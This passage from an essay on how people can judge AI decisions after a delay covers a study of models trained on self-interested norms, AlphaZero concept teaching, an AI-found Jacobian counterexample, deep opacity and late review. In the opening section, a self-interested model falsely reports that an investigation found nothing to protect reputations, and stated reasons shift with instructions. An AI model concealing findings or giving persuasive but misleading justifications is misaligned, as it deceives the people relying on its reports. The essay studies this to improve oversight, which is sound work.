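Researchers trained two versions of each of three small models, one on ordinary rules about fairness and cheating and the other on rules rewritten to favour self-interest. They gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that executives had interfered in an investigation. In that case, the self-interested version of the LLaMA model chose to say that the investigation had found nothing, "to maintain confidentiality and avoid reputational damage". Two people coded a sample of responses without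 knowing which version had produced each one, and found that this version appealed to self-interest 85% of the time. The original model mostly cited safety rules and moral principles.

In a separate test, 63.4% of the self-interested version's responses broke the norm but were internally consistent, compared with 8.3% for the original. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people can contest a vague or contradictory defence of a harmful act more easily than a clear one. A later reader who looks only for contradictions would pass most of these responses.

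The researchers could also change the models' stated reasons with an instruction. When they told the models to value honesty and fairness, every sampled justification appealed to moral principle, even from the version trained on self-interest. The opposite instruction made the original model cite self-interest 85% of the time. Each group had only about 20 responses, but the changes were very large. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want companies to document the norms in their training data as well as log the reasons. The log should also include the instructions, because without them a later reader couldn't tell a system's usual priorities from those it had been told to display.

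An investigator can rerun an AI system, but nobody can repeat the surgeon's operation on the same gallbladder without the flight to catch. If the hospital kept the exact camera feed and the version of the system it used, researchers could alter one feature of the picture and see whether the advice to stop changed. The hint tests work this way, and they detect the hint's influence without trusting anything the model wrote. But a company that updates or retires its models may destroy the best evidence. Young couldn't be sure he was testing the same version of DeepSeek-R1 as Chen and colleagues.

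### When people caught up with a machine

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing itself and became stronger than any human, but it gave no reasons for its moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to recover some of its ideas in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that another AI program could learn from and that contained something missing from human games.

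Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same ideas. Calculated from the reported percentages, three of the players improved from 0 to 5, 4 to 7, and 3 to 5 correct out of 12, and the fourth improved from 6 to 7 out of 16.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which let White sacrifice a queen later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster understood the idea and called it clever.

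The experiment shows that people can sometimes learn a machine's reasons years later, but four players are weak evidence of how often this happens. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the researchers had already discarded the ideas that seemed hard to teach. Even so, the teaching failed for at least one idea, when a grandmaster who had found the right move before the lesson missed a similar one afterwards. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports only that the results "suggest" an improvement.

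In July 2026, mathematicians caught up with an AI's result in about a day. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that if a map turns one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying, and you can undo it near every point, then you can undo it everywhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Claude Fable 5 was working on the problem during the football World Cup final on 19 July. The next day, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, a map of three numbers. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a machine check of it.

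People can check much of it by hand. The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Its third output is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, which is 0 for the first list and 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second. Similar sums confirm the other two outputs. Since two different lists give the same output, nobody can undo the map everywhere. A longer but routine calculation shows that it can still be undone near every point.

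None of this explains why the map works, or why more than a thousand terms that could have spoiled it all cancel. Terence Tao explained most of this on 21 July in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The main idea resembles splitting 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5, into one prime and the product of the other two, which can be done in three ways: 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6. Likewise, a typical cubic polynomial splits in three ways into a linear polynomial and a quadratic one. The cubic alone doesn't determine which pair produced it, but someone who also knows roughly what the pair was can recover the pair exactly.

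To finish the argument, Tao had to show that a suitable collection of these pairs behaves like ordinary three-dimensional space. He proved this by calculation, but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. He also didn't claim that the AI found its map this way, though neither point matters for the conjecture.

In both cases, people knew that the machine was right before they knew why. AlphaZero won its games, and anyone could check the map, so researchers had good reason to keep looking for an explanation. But a researcher who returns to puzzling surgical advice doesn't know whether it contains an insight or a mistake, and could spend years looking for reasons behind an error.

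### Will people keep catching up?

In 2026 several writers warned that the reasons might not be reconstructed. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, thinks AI systems may express discoveries in concepts that don't match ours, and make more discoveries than anyone can sort through. Human scientists would then mostly be trying to understand what the machines had found. He admits that people already act on things they don't fully understand. Millions have taken the diabetes drug metformin, though its mechanism is still partly unknown. But the drug came out of a long series of human experiments, so people knew a great deal about how to use it.

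AI may also widen the gap by building more AI. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West warn that systems now refine other systems in cycles that "can outpace human understanding". They want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations people can examine. The evidence about hints suggests that people would need to test those explanations too.

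Science and engineering already provide examples. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* says that AI has designed computer chips too complex for human engineers to understand. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes with very high accuracy but gives no explanation that a person could understand.

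Most of this is prediction or example, and nobody has measured how fast understanding is falling behind. A success like Tao's does least to answer the worry about volume. If AI systems produce 100 results a week, and each takes one of 20 experts a week to explain, the backlog grows by 80 a week even though the experts can explain every result they pick up.

Some reasons may be impossible to reconstruct. Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) distinguishes systems that only their users can't explain, systems that analysts can't explain either, and systems that analysts could not possibly explain. In the first case, such as a bank that knows why it refused a loan but won't say, nobody needs to wait, because a court can order the bank to answer. Better tools may help analysts in the second case. In the third, which Müller calls deep opacity, waiting achieves nothing. Someone who proposes to wait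 usually can't tell whether they face the second case or the third.

### What a late judgment can do

A late judgment can correct a practice. After Flight 447, airlines could train pilots to recognise a stall at high altitude, regardless of how much blame the dead crew deserved. But the correction comes too late for decisions made in the meantime. If an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day and investigators take two years to find a fault, the system will have made 730,000 decisions by then.

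A delayed judgment can also lead to compensation, provided that whoever owes it can still pay. The salesman could accept money for his drain in ten years, if he is still alive and the hospital still exists.

How well a delayed judgment deters depends on what the agent expects. Judged promptly by an expert, the surgeon in the earlier model had an incentive of 60 to act well, against a cost of 20. Suppose instead that the review is due in ten years and has an even chance of happening, and that she has an 80% chance of still being in practice. Her incentive falls to 24, just above the cost. If a penalty ten years away worries her half as much as one today, it falls to 12, and she cuts the corner. A guaranteed review would bring it back to 24, so it helps a great deal if agents know that somebody will look. Fines can't deter an AI model that its maker has retired, but the prospect of a review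 can still influence the maker.

People don't always have to wait for a full reconstruction before they act. Flight 447 had sent automatic messages that showed inconsistent airspeeds, and within months European regulators ordered airlines to replace the type of probe involved. That was well over a year before anyone heard the cockpit recording. The regulators didn't have to judge the pilots to give the order, and if it had been a mistake, it would have cost only the price of some new probes.

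Waiting is much worse when the act can't be undone. If a hospital lets an opaque system choose which patients have an organ removed, it can't restore the organs once researchers understand why the system chose those patients.

A promise that someone will eventually understand the system also needs a date, because otherwise nobody can be said to have broken it. A hospital could license an AI adviser for five years and name the people who will examine a sample of its decisions. The licence would lapse unless they had reconstructed enough of the reasons. The people who wanted to use the system, instead of the patients, would then bear the consequences of failing to understand it.
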